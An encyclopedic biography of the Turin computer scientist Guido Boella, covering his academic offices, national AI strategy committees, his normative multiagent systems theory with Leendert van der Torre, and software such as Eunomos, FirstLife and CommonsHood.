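# Guido Boella: computer scientist at the University of Turin and co-founder of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

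## Education, academic career and public posts, 1995 to 2026

Guido Boella (born 1969) is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at the University of Turin, where he has spent his academic career. With Leendert van der Torre, he helped found the field of normative multiagent systems, the study of how artificial agents can represent, follow and break norms. He later built software for law and for local communities, and he is a co-founder of SIpEIA, the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. From 2018 he also held posts in university government, in industrial technology transfer and on expert committees for the Italian state. Most of those posts have ended, though many online biographies still list them as current.

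### From philosophy to software agents

Boella graduated in philosophy at Turin in 1995, with top marks and honours. His specialisation is listed as "Computer Philosophy" in his English CV of October 2023 (Università di Torino, *Curriculum Vitae Guido Boella*). His thesis was on "Planning and linguistic acts". In AI, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. A linguistic act, which philosophers more often call a "speech act", is an utterance considered as an action. For example, asking someone to shut a window is a way of getting it shut, just as shutting it yourself is. A program that treats utterances as actions can plan what to say with the same methods it uses to plan what to do.

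He then took a doctorate in computer science, also at Turin, with a dissertation called "Cooperation among economically rational agents". The agents are software agents, programs that choose their own actions to pursue goals. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that cooperate, compete or negotiate with each other.

"Economically rational" is the economist's notion of rationality. For each action *a* open to it, the agent weighs the value *U* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and it picks the action with the highest total:

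EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

An agent built this way has trouble cooperating. In an invented example, two warehouse robots are clearing a floor together and one finds an aisle blocked. Sending a warning takes the first robot 1 unit of effort and saves the second robot 10. If the first robot's *U* counts only its own effort, a warning scores −1 and silence scores 0, so it sends no warning and the pair wastes 10 units to save 1. A designer can fix this by making *U* count the whole team's effort, so that a warning scores +9. Or the designer can leave *U* counting only the robot's own effort and add a penalty of, say, 2 units for silence, so that a warning scores −1 and silence −2. The second fix is a rule backed by a sanction, the kind of thing Boella went on to study with van der Torre.

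Boella's two CVs of October 2023 differ slightly on when his doctorate ended. The English CV dates it from 1995 to 1999. According to the Italian one, the Università di Torino's *Curriculum vitae di Guido Boella*, he obtained the title in 2000 after four years on a doctoral scholarship. Both may well be right, since he could have finished his studies in 1999 and received the degree some months later.

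### Academic ranks

In 1999 Boella was a visiting scholar at Berkeley and became a *ricercatore* (researcher, then the lowest permanent rank in an Italian university) in Turin's computer science department. He became an associate professor in 2006 and was a visiting professor in Luxembourg in 2009 and 2010.

Boella's CVs give different years for his full professorship. The Italian CV and an older Italian version from his years as head of department, the Università di Torino's *Curriculum vitae di Guido Boella*, give 2015, while the English CV gives 2016. His name is on an electoral roll, apparently one of full professors of computer science, in the Università di Palermo's *Elettorati provvisori della Sessione Speciale 2016* (2016), but that fits either date.

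Boella taught computer science students first-year courses on programming and computer architecture, and later a master's course on cognitive systems. He also taught law students legal informatics, the use of computing to represent, search and manage law. He was secretary of the computer science degree council from 2004 to 2008, then a member of the departmental board from 2010 and of its research committee from 2013. Members of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence elected him to their executive board for 2007 to 2009.

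The older CV describes Boella's research group, Social Computing, as having just over ten people. By October 2023 he was leading two associate professors, one researcher and thirty doctoral students, postdocs and scholarship holders. Over the same period his Google Scholar citations rose from about 4,000 to 7,400, and his h-index from 33 to 45, meaning that 45 of his papers had at least 45 citations each. These are his own figures, and Google Scholar includes citations that more selective databases leave out. The older CV also gives his figures from one such database, Scopus, as 1,959 citations and an h-index of 22.

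### Offices at the University of Turin

Boella became the department's vice-director for research in September 2015. He was its director from October 2018 to October 2021 and sat in the university's Academic Senate during that term.

In 2022 the rector next appointed Boella *Vice-Rettore Vicario* by decree, according to the Università di Torino's *Nomina Vice-Rettore Vicario per la promozione dei rapporti con le imprese* (2022), though his English CV dates the post from 2021. He was to promote relations with companies and their trade associations, and to coordinate the university's work with industrial innovation projects in the area. At Turin the title, which the university translates as Deputy Vice-Rector, ranks below that of an ordinary vice-rector. The Università di Torino's *Vice Rectors and Rector's delegates*, from that period, lists Boella as one of five people at that level, below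 eight vice-rectors. The post has caused some confusion, mostly because "vicario" usually suggests the person who stands in for the chief, so an Italian reader could easily take the holder for the second-in-command of the whole university. The rector's deputy was Giulia Carluccio.

At some point his responsibilities expanded to include AI. According to a biography in SIpEIA's *Book of Abstracts* from its February 2026 conference in Rome, he "has been Vice-Rector for AI" at Turin.

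Boella is not in the team that a new rector, Cristina Prandi, appointed in October 2025. The Università di Torino's *Decreto Rettorale n. 9408 del 13/10/2025* (2025) lists all its members: eight vice-rectors, three deputy vice-rectors and many delegates, with terms running to October 2027. Prandi divided Boella's former responsibilities between two people. Marco Pironti, the vice-rector for innovation, is responsible for technology transfer and collaboration with companies, and Marco Aldinucci is the interim delegate for AI, open science and research data.

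### National expert groups

Boella's first substantial national post was on the commission that awards the National Scientific Qualification in computer science. He gives his term as 2016 to 2018 in both CVs. Candidates generally need this qualification before an Italian university can appoint them as associate or full professors, so the members of each field's commission have considerable influence over who can make a career in it.

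In April 2020 Italy's ministry for universities and research (Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca) set up an unpaid commission of experts to help draft the National Research Programme for 2021 to 2027. It put Boella in the AI group, led by the computer vision researcher Rita Cucchiara. Of the group's eight original members, six were computer engineers, one specialised in medical imaging, and only Boella came from the field that Italian universities classify as computer science. The group had grown to eleven by November 2020, when its chapter appeared in the ministry's *Grande ambito di ricerca e innovazione* (2020).

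In the chapter, the experts argued for spending a lot of public money on AI research over a long period. They thought that Italian researchers were already strong, but that the country lagged its European neighbours in start-ups and its digital public services fell short of what citizens and firms needed. They set two broad goals. The first was to make AI the centre of Italy's computing effort for the decade, both to keep the country's standing in research and to build a domestic industry in AI software, hardware and services. The second was to turn Italy into a country that designs AI for every sector, if possible with some way of certifying that the systems are reliable.

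They sorted the research into six strands:

- AI for its own sake, meaning foundational work on learning and reasoning
- human-centred AI
- AI for health
- AI for society
- AI for the environment and critical infrastructure
- AI for industrial production

There are twelve technical objectives in addition to these strands. The one closest to Boella's training is to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning (reasoning by explicit rules and logic), partly so that people can understand how a system reached its answer. Another is to develop an Italian approach to AI that is trustworthy and "ethical by design".

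The experts proposed a National AI Research Project to bring together industry and researchers from every discipline with an interest in AI. They also proposed a National Institute for Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the National Institute for Nuclear Physics, which they credited with securing Italy's lasting success in physics. The institute would coordinate existing public and private centres as well as the large computing facilities. The Ministero dell'Università e della Ricerca attached a notice that the document expresses the experts' opinions and is not an official position. The document lists the experts by group, so it is not possible to tell which passages, if any, are Boella's.

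In October 2023 the government created a committee to rewrite Italy's national AI strategy. Its thirteen members, presented in November, included Boella, according to *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) by the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which provided the committee's secretariat. The coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, and the other members included Cucchiara again and Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advised Pope Francis on AI. The final strategy, covering 2024 to 2026, was online in July 2024, by which time the committee had fourteen members (AgID, 2024). It recommended a new Italian agency to carry out the supervisory role that European AI rules require of each country. The agency would work alongside a foundation in charge of implementing and monitoring the strategy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 2024-2026 Strategy*.

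Boella is not on the successor committee, which the Italian prime minister's office appointed on 6 May 2026 to update the strategy for 2026 to 2028 (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Five of the thirteen people on the 2023 list returned, including Greco and Benanti. Ministries nominated several of the new members, so his absence need not reflect any judgement on his earlier work.

### CIM4.0

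Competence Industry Manufacturing 4.0 (CIM4.0, now usually called CIM) is a centre in Turin that helps manufacturers adopt new technology. It belongs to a national network of such centres. Its members include the University of Turin, the Politecnico (the city's technical university) and a number of companies. It specialises in digital technology and AI in factories, and in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. By its own count, it provided about 39,000 hours of specialist courses in 2025, involving more than 1,600 firms.

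Boella was vice-president of CIM from 2019, according to his English CV. CIM's undated notice *Professors Luca Iuliano and Guido Boella appointed* records his appointment to the post and that of Iuliano, a professor at the Politecnico, as president.

Boella is no longer vice-president of CIM or a member of its board. In May 2026 the centre's members elected a new board for three financial years, and his name is not among the twelve that CIM (2026) published. Iuliano remains president. Pironti, the vice-rector who had taken over the university's business relations seven months earlier, is now vice-president. The other seats belong to the chief executive, companies such as Stellantis, Leonardo and Michelin, and local business bodies. The university seems to give its seat to whoever handles its dealings with industry, though Boella took the CIM post two or three years before he took on that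 role at the university.

The profile *Guido Boella* on the centre's website lists him as current vice-president of CIM4.0 and "Deputy Rector" of the university. He no longer holds either post, and the university post had a less grand title. The SIpEIA biography of February 2026 also lists him as vice-president of CIM, which was out of date within four months.

### The innovation hubs and other current projects

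A European Digital Innovation Hub is an EU-backed centre that helps small firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. A hub typically lets clients try a technology before paying for it, trains their staff, and helps them find funding and partners. It serves organisations that could use AI but have nobody in-house who knows where to start.

Boella helped write the proposals for two of the hubs. He coordinated the Circular Health hub, which had a budget of about €4 million, and was vice-coordinator of the Public Administration Intelligence hub, which had about €7 million. He also coordinated a forerunner of the health hub, Circular Health for Industry, which applied AI to health and food. That project had a budget of about €1 million, with money from the Compagnia di San Paolo, a Turin foundation. Before that, he was scientific lead of Casa nel Parco, an €11 million health project with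 25 academic and industrial partners and funding from the Piedmont region.

Whether each of his projects is still running in December 2026 has to be worked out from its starting year and planned length. The University of Turin's page on him, *Boella Guido*, lists both for each grant but not the starting month, so a planned end date can only be estimated to within about a year. He is the scientific lead at Turin for all of the following projects.

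| Project | Start | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular Health hub (main EU grant) | 2023 | 36 months | between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 |
| Futurama (digital and creative education) | 2023 | 36 months | between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026 |
| Public Administration Intelligence hub | 2024 | 27 months | between spring 2026 and spring 2027 |
| CORPUS (redesign of public space) | 2024 | 30 months | between mid-2026 and mid-2027 |
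| Piemonte, Intelligenza Artificiale e Salute (AI and health in Piedmont) | 2025 | 30 months | between mid-2027 and mid-2028 |

Only the last of these projects should certainly still be running. The Circular Health hub is at or past the end of its original grant, and CORPUS probably is too, since its partners held their opening meeting at the end of February 2024. The Public Administration Intelligence hub may or may not have reached the end of its grant. Extensions are common in projects of this kind, so some may be running past their planned end dates. The SIpEIA biography doesn't show which projects are still active, because its list of the EU projects he "is the coordinator of" includes two, CO3 and NLAB4CIT, whose planned terms ended in 2022 and 2023.

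The University of Turin listed Boella as a first-tier (full) professor in late 2025, with 305 publications and 387 public engagement activities. He leads the computer science department's public engagement programme, which runs to at least 2029, and helps to coordinate an online magazine about AI. He co-founded SIpEIA, but the society's biography of him mentions no current office.

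## Norms for artificial agents: the work with Leendert van der Torre

Boella is best known for his work with Leendert van der Torre, a Dutch computer scientist who specialises in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. Van der Torre took his doctorate in Rotterdam in 1997 and spent the next two years in Germany and France, where he began to develop input/output logic (a logic of if-then rules) with David Makinson. He was back in the Netherlands when he and Boella began working on normative multiagent systems, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Leon van der Torre*. He moved to Luxembourg in January 2006.

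Boella was already working on norms before his collaboration with van der Torre. A paper he wrote with Rossana Damiano on "normative reactive agents" was runner-up for a prize at a 2002 workshop. In a paper with Leonardo Lesmo, he had argued that norms are useless without sanctions, and that a sanction is an action the normative system decides to take, so a model should treat the system as an agent. In *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* (2003), Boella and van der Torre credit the paper with Lesmo as the inspiration for their framework.

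They continued to publish together until at least 2021, though by then mostly on legal texts and software such as Eunomos.

### Building a field

In April 2005 Boella, van der Torre and Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University organised a symposium on the subject in Britain and wrote the preface to its proceedings, AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). The symposium drew sociologists and logicians as well as computer scientists. The three organisers then put together a double special issue of a journal. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen 2006) defined the new field's subject as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems. The designer has to represent the norms explicitly, the agents can decide whether to follow them, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents can change them.

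Software agents can disobey a norm, but not an ordinary restriction. A program that cannot open a file without a password isn't obeying a norm when it leaves the file shut, whereas one that can open the file but faces exclusion from the network for doing so must decide whether to comply. Boella and colleagues call norms "soft constraints" for this reason. A designer who uses them has to plan for violations, which means monitoring the agents and punishing some of them.

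Further meetings followed, at least three of them at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long seminars for computer scientists. The first was in March 2007 (Schloss Dagstuhl, *Normative Multi-agent Systems*, 2007), and the pair wrote a 35-page overview of their approach for it, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2007). The second, in March 2009, was the fourth workshop in the series by the University of Luxembourg's count. Boella co-edited the proceedings of both. Van der Torre co-edited the 2012 Dagstuhl volume without Boella, according to the list in Castelfranchi (2013). Boella's Italian CV lists him as chair of three Dagstuhl seminars.

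Boella was a visiting professor with the University of Luxembourg's Individual and Collective Reasoning team. According to his Università di Torino CV, two of his papers with van der Torre won best-paper awards. The first, from 2007, was on power in the negotiation of norms, and the second, from 2010 and also written with Serena Villata, was on trust in argumentation.

### The normative system as an agent

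In the earlier example of two warehouse robots, a penalty of 2 for silence was enough to make a selfish robot send a warning. The example assumed that the penalty would always be imposed. In practice, somebody has to notice the silence, decide that it breaks the rule and impose the penalty, and they may fail or decline to do any of these. It is therefore useful for a robot to predict what the enforcer will do when deciding whether to send the warning.

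Boella and van der Torre proposed that software agents should treat a normative system the way people treat each other, predicting its behaviour by working out what it believes and wants. Their model gives the system beliefs, desires and goals, all written as if-then rules, and ranks the rules by priority in case they conflict. When the system assigns one of its goals to an agent, that goal is an obligation for the agent. They call this the "your wish is my command" metaphor.

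Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, Boella and van der Torre say that members of the community delegate some of their goals, such as avoiding accidents, to the normative system. The members also expect the system to do what is needed to achieve those goals, including recognising and punishing violations.

An agent deciding whether to comply puts itself in the system's place to work out how the system would respond to each possible action. It then picks the action whose overall result it prefers. Researchers call this recursive modelling. It treats compliance as a two-player game, so the designer can use game theory.

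### What it takes to have an obligation

The most detailed definition is the one that Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, give in six clauses. Their running example is a rule against entering fenced fields. Let *a* be the agent, *n* the normative system, *x* what the agent ought to do (stay out), *s* the sanction and *Y* the circumstances (the field has a fence). Agent *a* has an obligation to do *x* in circumstances *Y*, with sanction *s*, if and only if all of the following hold:

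1. If *Y*, then *n* desires *x* and has it as a goal, and *n* has assigned this goal to *a*.
2. If *Y* and *a* fails to do *x*, then *n* desires, and has as a goal, to recognise this as a violation by *a*.
3. *n* desires that there be no violations.
4. If *Y* and *n* has recognised a violation, then *n* desires, and has as a goal, to impose *s* on *a*.
5. If *Y*, then *n* desires not to impose *s*.
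6. If *Y*, then *a* desires not to suffer *s*.

The system has both a goal of punishing violations and a desire not to punish. The desire stops it from punishing people who have done nothing wrong, since a sanction that fell on everyone would give nobody a reason to comply. Goals take priority over desires in this model, so the desire not to punish prevails only as long as everyone stays out of the field. Once somebody trespasses, the goals of recognising the violation and punishing it become active and override that desire.

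All six clauses describe motivations. Boella and van der Torre deliberately did not guarantee that the system will notice a trespasser or punish one it has noticed. They also separated recognition from punishment, so that the model can represent a police officer who sees an offence and lets the offender off with a warning. A shorter definition from 2004, which *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality* repeats, had combined the two.

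The last clause, clause 6, fails if a rich landowner doesn't mind paying the fine for trespass. By this definition, the landowner then has no obligation backed by that fine. Most lawyers would say that the landowner has the same obligation as everyone else but less reason to fear breaking it. The definition captures how a norm motivates an agent, which is what a designer of software agents needs, but it describes less well who is bound by a law.

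Boella and van der Torre define a permission as a further goal of the system not to treat a certain action as a violation in certain circumstances. If the law lets people enter a fenced field beside a river, this goal has a higher priority than the goal of treating trespass as a violation, so it creates an exception. In many systems of deontic logic, by contrast, an agent may do whatever it has no obligation to avoid.

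### Constitutive norms as beliefs

Much of the law defines what counts as a contract, a marriage or a piece of property, rather than telling people what to do. The philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an activity that exists without them, such as table manners, from rules that make an activity possible, such as the rules of chess. He called the second kind constitutive and gave their form as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as a five-euro note.

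In Boella and van der Torre's model, constitutive norms are the beliefs of the normative system:

*p* counts as *q* in context *C* for system *n* if and only if *n* believes that *p* and *C* together have *q* as a consequence.

An ordinary belief of this form might be that a glass breaks if someone drops it. The normative system's beliefs are different because their consequences are institutional facts, which exist only from the system's point of view. A fence is a physical object, but the field it encloses is somebody's property only because the system classifies it that way.

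This lets a designer write the trespass rule in two ways: forbid entering fenced fields, or add a constitutive norm that fenced fields count as property and forbid entering property. Both make the same people trespassers, so the constitutive norm might seem unnecessary.

Its advantage appears when the law changes. If inherited fields should be protected too, even without a fence, the first design requires a new prohibition with its own rules about violation and punishment, and the same work for any other norm that ought to cover inherited land. The second requires only adding the belief that an inherited field is the heir's property, and every norm about property then applies to it. Boella and van der Torre compare this to data abstraction in programming, where a programmer can change how a program stores a type of data without rewriting the procedures that use it. They advise designers to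 introduce constitutive norms when many rules share the same conditions or when the rules change often, because otherwise the extra layer may not be worth the complexity.

The riverside exception can also take either form. The system can permit people to enter fenced fields by the river, or it can exclude such fields from what counts as property. Boella and van der Torre sketch a proof that the two designs are equivalent, meaning that the same violations occur in the same situations. This seems right, but they also list the goal of keeping people out among the results of both designs, which looks like a slip. In the second design that goal applies only to property, and the riverside field is no longer property.

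They changed their 2004 model for this account. In that model every fact counted as itself, so a fence counted as a fence. They argued that a physical fact and a legal category are different sorts of thing, and switched to a version of input/output logic in which a rule's input doesn't automatically reappear in its output.

### An illustration: parking illegally

An invented example shows what the model adds to an ordinary calculation of costs and benefits. A driver gains 10 by parking illegally and risks a fine of 40. If the chance of being caught is *p*, parking illegally is worth

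10 − 40*p*

At a 20% chance of being caught, the expected payoff is 10 − 8 = 2, so the driver parks. At 30%, it is 10 − 12 = −2, so the driver finds a legal space. The break-even point is 25%.

The calculation treats *p* as a given, but in Boella and van der Torre's model the driver has to work out what the normative system will do. There are several ways to escape a fine. The traffic warden may never pass, or may see the car and decide that five minutes outside a pharmacy is not a violation. If the warden does report the car, the city may decide that chasing the fine costs more than it brings in. In *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) count it as a strength of the model that it covers many ways of breaking a norm in the belief that no sanction will follow. These distinctions also help the city. If it wants to raise *p* from 20% to 30%, it has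 to decide whether to hire wardens, give them clearer instructions or collect more of the fines.

In their 2003 paper on virtual communities, Boella and van der Torre describe chains of authority in which each enforcer is subject to norms from the level above, up to a top level that nobody supervises. In their example, a group of organisations shares computing resources, and the central authority obliges each member to give the others access. A member that has had bad experiences with a particular user and fears damage to its machines may prefer to refuse access and accept a temporary ban from the group. For the same reason, a driver who wants to predict what the warden will do may need to know whether anyone checks the warden's work.

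A selfish agent in the model considers only its own desires and goals, but the designer can also create agents that adopt their obligations as goals. A driver of that type would look for a legal parking space even if the chance of a fine were 1%. The cost-benefit calculation can account for such a driver only if someone adds a number for the discomfort of breaking the law.

However, the model doesn't include probabilities. An agent ranks outcomes by which of its desires and goals they leave unfulfilled, and predicts a single response from the system, so the driver expects either a fine or no fine. The model is good at explaining why a fine might not arrive, but it can't distinguish a 20% chance of a fine from a 30% chance. A designer who needs both the explanation and the probability would have to combine the model with the ordinary calculation.

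### The objection that a legal system has no mind

The obvious objection is that a legal system has no mind, so it can't want anybody to stay out of a field, though legislators and judges can.

Boella and van der Torre agree, and say that they are speaking metaphorically. Their fullest answer is in the 2005 paper on the theory of mind, psychologists' name for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can treat something as a rational agent whenever this helps us predict what it will do, whether or not it really has beliefs and desires. People talk this way about cats, and even about screws, as when they say that a screw "refuses" to turn.

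They also build the distinction into their mathematical model, which separates real agents, human or artificial, from socially constructed ones such as groups and legal systems. A constructed agent exists only as long as some real agents attribute beliefs and goals to it, rather than "in the usual sense of the term". It can act only through representatives such as judges and police officers. The model also addresses the worry that citizens need to know the law, but nobody can look inside a mind to check what it wants. A legal system's goals are public from the start because the community as a whole attributes them to it.

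This seems a sufficient defence of a way to program software agents. If an agent predicts fines correctly by pretending that the city has goals, nothing is wrong with that. The field doesn't depend on the pretence either, since the 2006 definition of a normative multiagent system makes no assumptions about how agents work inside.

But Boella and van der Torre also make a bolder, psychological claim in the 2005 paper: people really do understand institutions by applying the ability they use to understand each other. They support it with other theorists' work, including George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's argument that people grasp abstract things through metaphors drawn from more familiar ones, as when they talk about time in terms of space. They call their view "cognitively plausible" and report no experiments. It may well be true of a taxpayer wondering what the tax office wants, but it is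 less obviously true of someone who stops at a red light out of habit.

The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor raised a related difficulty for theories that explain norms by what goes on in people's minds. In *Intentional compliance with normative systems*, Sartor (2012) pointed out that large normative systems successfully guide people who don't have the whole system in their heads. He was writing about the theory of Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, and his point doesn't apply directly to Boella and van der Torre, who put the goals in the system rather than in the citizen. It still creates a problem for them, because their citizen needs to know the system's goals to predict its reaction, and nobody knows an entire national legal code. They could reply that a driver needs to know only the part about parking. That is plausible for parking, but harder to defend where the relevant rules are scattered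 across many laws and the citizen relies on a lawyer to find them.

### Changing norms and connecting arguments

Boella and van der Torre wrote two papers with Gabriella Pigozzi on what a logical theory of how legislators repeal and add norms should look like. The first, from 2009, was a finalist for an award at the main international conference on multi-agent systems, and the second appeared in 2016. Both start from the AGM theory of belief change, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which sets conditions for adding and removing beliefs rationally. One condition, called recovery, requires that anyone who gives up a belief and then takes it back should end up with everything they believed at the start.

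AGM theory deals with plain statements, but a norm has the form "if this, then that". Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre replaced the statements with if-then rules, checked which of AGM's conditions still made sense, and found that some did not. The recovery condition requires that repealing a norm and re-enacting it in the same words restore all the consequences of the old code. It holds in some versions of input/output logic and fails in others.

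The other result, from 2014, concerns argumentation frameworks, which represent a debate as a network of arguments that attack one another. A rule called a semantics determines which arguments are accepted. Boella and van der Torre, with Pietro Baroni, Federico Cerutti, Massimiliano Giacomin and Serena Villata, treated parts of a network as components with inputs and outputs, and studied when one component can replace another without affecting the rest of the debate.

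For example, suppose that argument A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks D, and that an argument stands if everything attacking it has fallen. If A stands, B falls, so C stands and D falls. If something else defeats A, then B stands, C falls and D stands. In both cases, D stands only if A falls, just as it would if A attacked D directly. A single attack from A to D can therefore replace B and C without changing whether A or D stands. Larger networks are less simple, and whether such a replacement preserves the outcome can depend on the semantics.

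Van der Torre still works on norms and AI. According to his Ruhr University Bochum biography, he helped found the game-theoretic approach to normative multiagent systems. His 2025 papers include *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* and, according to the bibliography dblp, a paper on input/output logic. He and Makinson had begun developing that logic before he started working with Boella, and he and Boella used it to define an obligation.

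## Software for law and for local communities

From about 2009, Boella spent more of his time building software for people outside computer science. His first users were lawyers and compliance officers. Later he also built tools for residents, schools and neighbourhood associations.

### ICT4LAW, Nomotika and the joint doctorate

From 2009 to 2012, Boella led ICT4LAW, a project with funding from the Piedmont region. Its budget was €5 million, according to his Italian-language University of Turin CV. Its researchers developed Eunomos, a system for storing legislation and tracking changes to it. In 2010 Boella co-founded Nomotika, a university spin-off that sold Menslegis, a compliance service based on Eunomos. Nomotika was also a partner in EUCases (2013 to 2015), a €1.5 million EU project on linking European and national laws and court decisions as open data. Boella was its scientific coordinator.

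He also co-wrote the proposal for an international joint doctorate in Law, Science and Technology, which started in 2012. The University of Bologna led the programme, with partners including the universities of Luxembourg and Tilburg and the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Boella was its deputy coordinator until 2018, according to the same CV, and was still on its teaching board in 2023.

The fullest account of Eunomos is by Boella, Di Caro and colleagues (2016), in *Eunomos, a legal document and knowledge management system for the Web*. They begin by noting that Italy produces thousands of laws a year, and that banks expect each employee to know about 6,000 pages of internal rules as well. A new law can also override an old one without mentioning it, so even a careful reader of the old law may not realise it no longer applies.

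### How a law enters Eunomos

Every day, programs called web spiders download new laws from official websites. By 2016 the database held about 70,000 Italian national laws. A parser converts each text into XML, a format that marks where every article and paragraph begins and ends, and gives each one a permanent identifier. Eunomos can then link to a single article instead of a whole law, which is useful because Italian laws often cover several unrelated subjects.

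Another program finds references from one law to another and classifies each by its effect. Some only mention the other law, while others repeal or rewrite it. The program classifies them by matching the wording against hand-written rules. For example, the verb *sopprimere* ("to suppress") usually signals a repeal, but if *da* ("by") and a second reference follow it, one article is replacing another. Eunomos therefore tries the replacement rule first and uses the repeal rule only if the first doesn't match.

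The developers tested this step on 180 files in which legal experts at Bologna had marked 2,306 changes to legislation. Eunomos found 86.6% of the changes, and 98.56% of those it reported were correct about both the type of change and the provisions involved. An earlier system had found 71.7% of the changes in the same files, and 83% of those it reported were correct.

Eunomos misses far more changes than it falsely reports because each rule describes one narrow pattern. A narrow rule rarely produces a false report, but somebody has to write a new one for every pattern. Missed changes are also worse for a compliance officer, since a false report wastes a few minutes but a missed repeal could leave a bank following a legal rule that no longer exists. The developers don't report whether they used the same 180 files to write the rules, which would inflate the scores.

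Eunomos then sorts articles by subject. It uses a support vector machine, a program that treats each text as a point in space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between categories. The developers had 156 texts that people had already sorted into 15 categories. Their best result, 92.72% accuracy, came from an easier version of the task, with 110 texts in five categories. Accuracy was lower when they included the smaller categories. The categories also overlap a lot. In the full collection, only two thirds of the texts had their closest match in their own category. Eunomos would probably make more mistakes in everyday use, with all the categories, than the best figure suggests.

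References are no help when a new law silently overrides an old one. For these cases Eunomos lists the laws with the most similar vocabulary. It gives each word in a law a weight, which is higher if the word is common in that law and rare in the others. The weights form a vector, and the similarity of two laws with vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity score is 1 if the laws use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Eunomos ends the list at the largest drop between neighbouring scores. If the scores were 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.41 and 0.38, it would keep the first three laws. A person then has to read them and add any missing link by hand.

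### Tying words to legal concepts

The meaning of a legal term can vary by country and year. Eunomos handles this with the Legal Taxonomy Syllabus, a tool for building legal ontologies (structured, machine-readable descriptions of legal concepts and how they relate). Boella and colleagues presented the Syllabus in 2007, before ICT4LAW began.

The tool stores terms and concepts separately. The word "contract", for instance, can point to both the concept of a bargain in common law and that of an agreement in civil law. Each concept links to the passages of law that define it. If a new law changes a definition, the old concept stays in the database with a dated link to its replacement. Searches normally show the current concept, but a lawyer handling a dispute over a ten-year-old contract can ask for the definitions in force at the time.

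When somebody adds a concept, Eunomos searches the database for other places where it occurs. The search allows for some variation in grammar, so an entry for *direttore di banca* (bank director) also finds the feminine *direttrice di banca*.

This software uses little of Boella's theory of norms. The developers left out logical rules because they thought the people maintaining the database would find them too complicated. In 2016 they were planning to translate legal texts into formulas of input/output logic, as in his work with van der Torre, but this was still at the research stage.

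### What a compliance officer sees

In Eunomos, a compliance officer chooses a subject, such as banking, and searches within it. The matching laws appear in date order. The officer can open a law and see only the articles that concern banking, and can read a cross-referenced article by hovering over its link. When a new law affects the subject, Eunomos alerts the officer.

For banks and insurers, the developers added records of individual duties. Each record lists what the law requires or forbids, who has to act, who is affected, the offence and the penalty. An officer can search for every duty of a "responsible" person and also get the duties of directors and chief executives, because the ontology treats both as kinds of responsible person.

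Much of this depends on staff whom the developers call knowledge engineers. They add laws that the spiders missed, correct the parser's errors, and check the type of each reference and the subject of each article. They also create the concepts, look for silent changes and write explanations in plain language. Eunomos makes suggestions for many of these steps, and several clients can share the cost. The developers acknowledged that the system needed considerable maintenance, partly because a spider may stop working when an official website changes.

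The tests measured parts of the software, but not whether compliance officers using it missed fewer changes in the law or worked faster, which a bank would want to know before paying for it. Four of the six authors disclosed that they were partners in Nomotika, so they had a financial interest in the product.

### FirstLife

FirstLife is a social network built on a map. It began with €700,000 from a 2012 call for projects by Italy's research ministry. *FirstLife. A geo-social network to support participation in urban design* (Lupi, Calafiore and colleagues, 2017) describes users adding places, events, news and stories to the map and starting discussions. The network also has a newsfeed. People can find out what is happening in a nearby square by looking at it on the map, without having to know or follow the organisers.

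One of the larger uses of FirstLife was Teencarto, a project by the university and the City of Turin. More than 600 teenagers from 16 high schools mapped the places they used, according to *Researching and Enabling Youth Geographies in the Digital and Material City* (Pettenati, Dansero and Calafiore, 2019). The researchers then analysed the map to see how teenagers used the city and how they thought it could be better. This was a good way to collect the views of people city planners seldom hear from. However, the teenagers took part through their schools, so the number is weak evidence of how many would have used FirstLife by choice.

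Boella also led Turin's part in WeGovNow, a €4 million EU project that ran from 2016 to 2019 according to his English Università di Torino CV. His group worked with University College London, Heidelberg University and the makers of LiquidFeedback, a program for online debate and voting. In *WeGovNow*, Boella, Francis and colleagues (2018) described the result as a map-based platform for involving people in local civic life.

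### CommonsHood

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, so no single owner can quietly alter it. Its best-known use is Bitcoin. Boella's group started working on blockchains in 2017 and built CommonsHood, a wallet app for local groups. *CommonsHood* (Balbo, Boella and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal of letting ordinary people create their own tokens, which until then had required a programmer.

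A token in CommonsHood is a digital record of something of value, such as a discount, a prepaid card or the right to borrow a drill. The user chooses what the token stands for, can attach a "manifesto" explaining the rules in plain language, and sends tokens to other people's wallets, for instance through a QR code. A shop could issue discount coupons this way, and an association could reward its volunteers.

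The group first worked out the design of CommonsHood with residents and officials during Co-City, an EU-funded project that ran in Turin from 2017. Co-City centred on "pacts of collaboration", agreements under which residents and the city look after shared buildings and spaces together. One pact concerned a former Lancia car factory in via Cumiana (Urban Innovative Actions, 2020). CommonsHood only reached the design and first testing stages during Co-City, according to Cristina Viano's doctoral thesis, *Blockchain for civic initiatives in the urban space* (2024). Viano was a member of the CommonsHood team, and Boella co-supervised the thesis.

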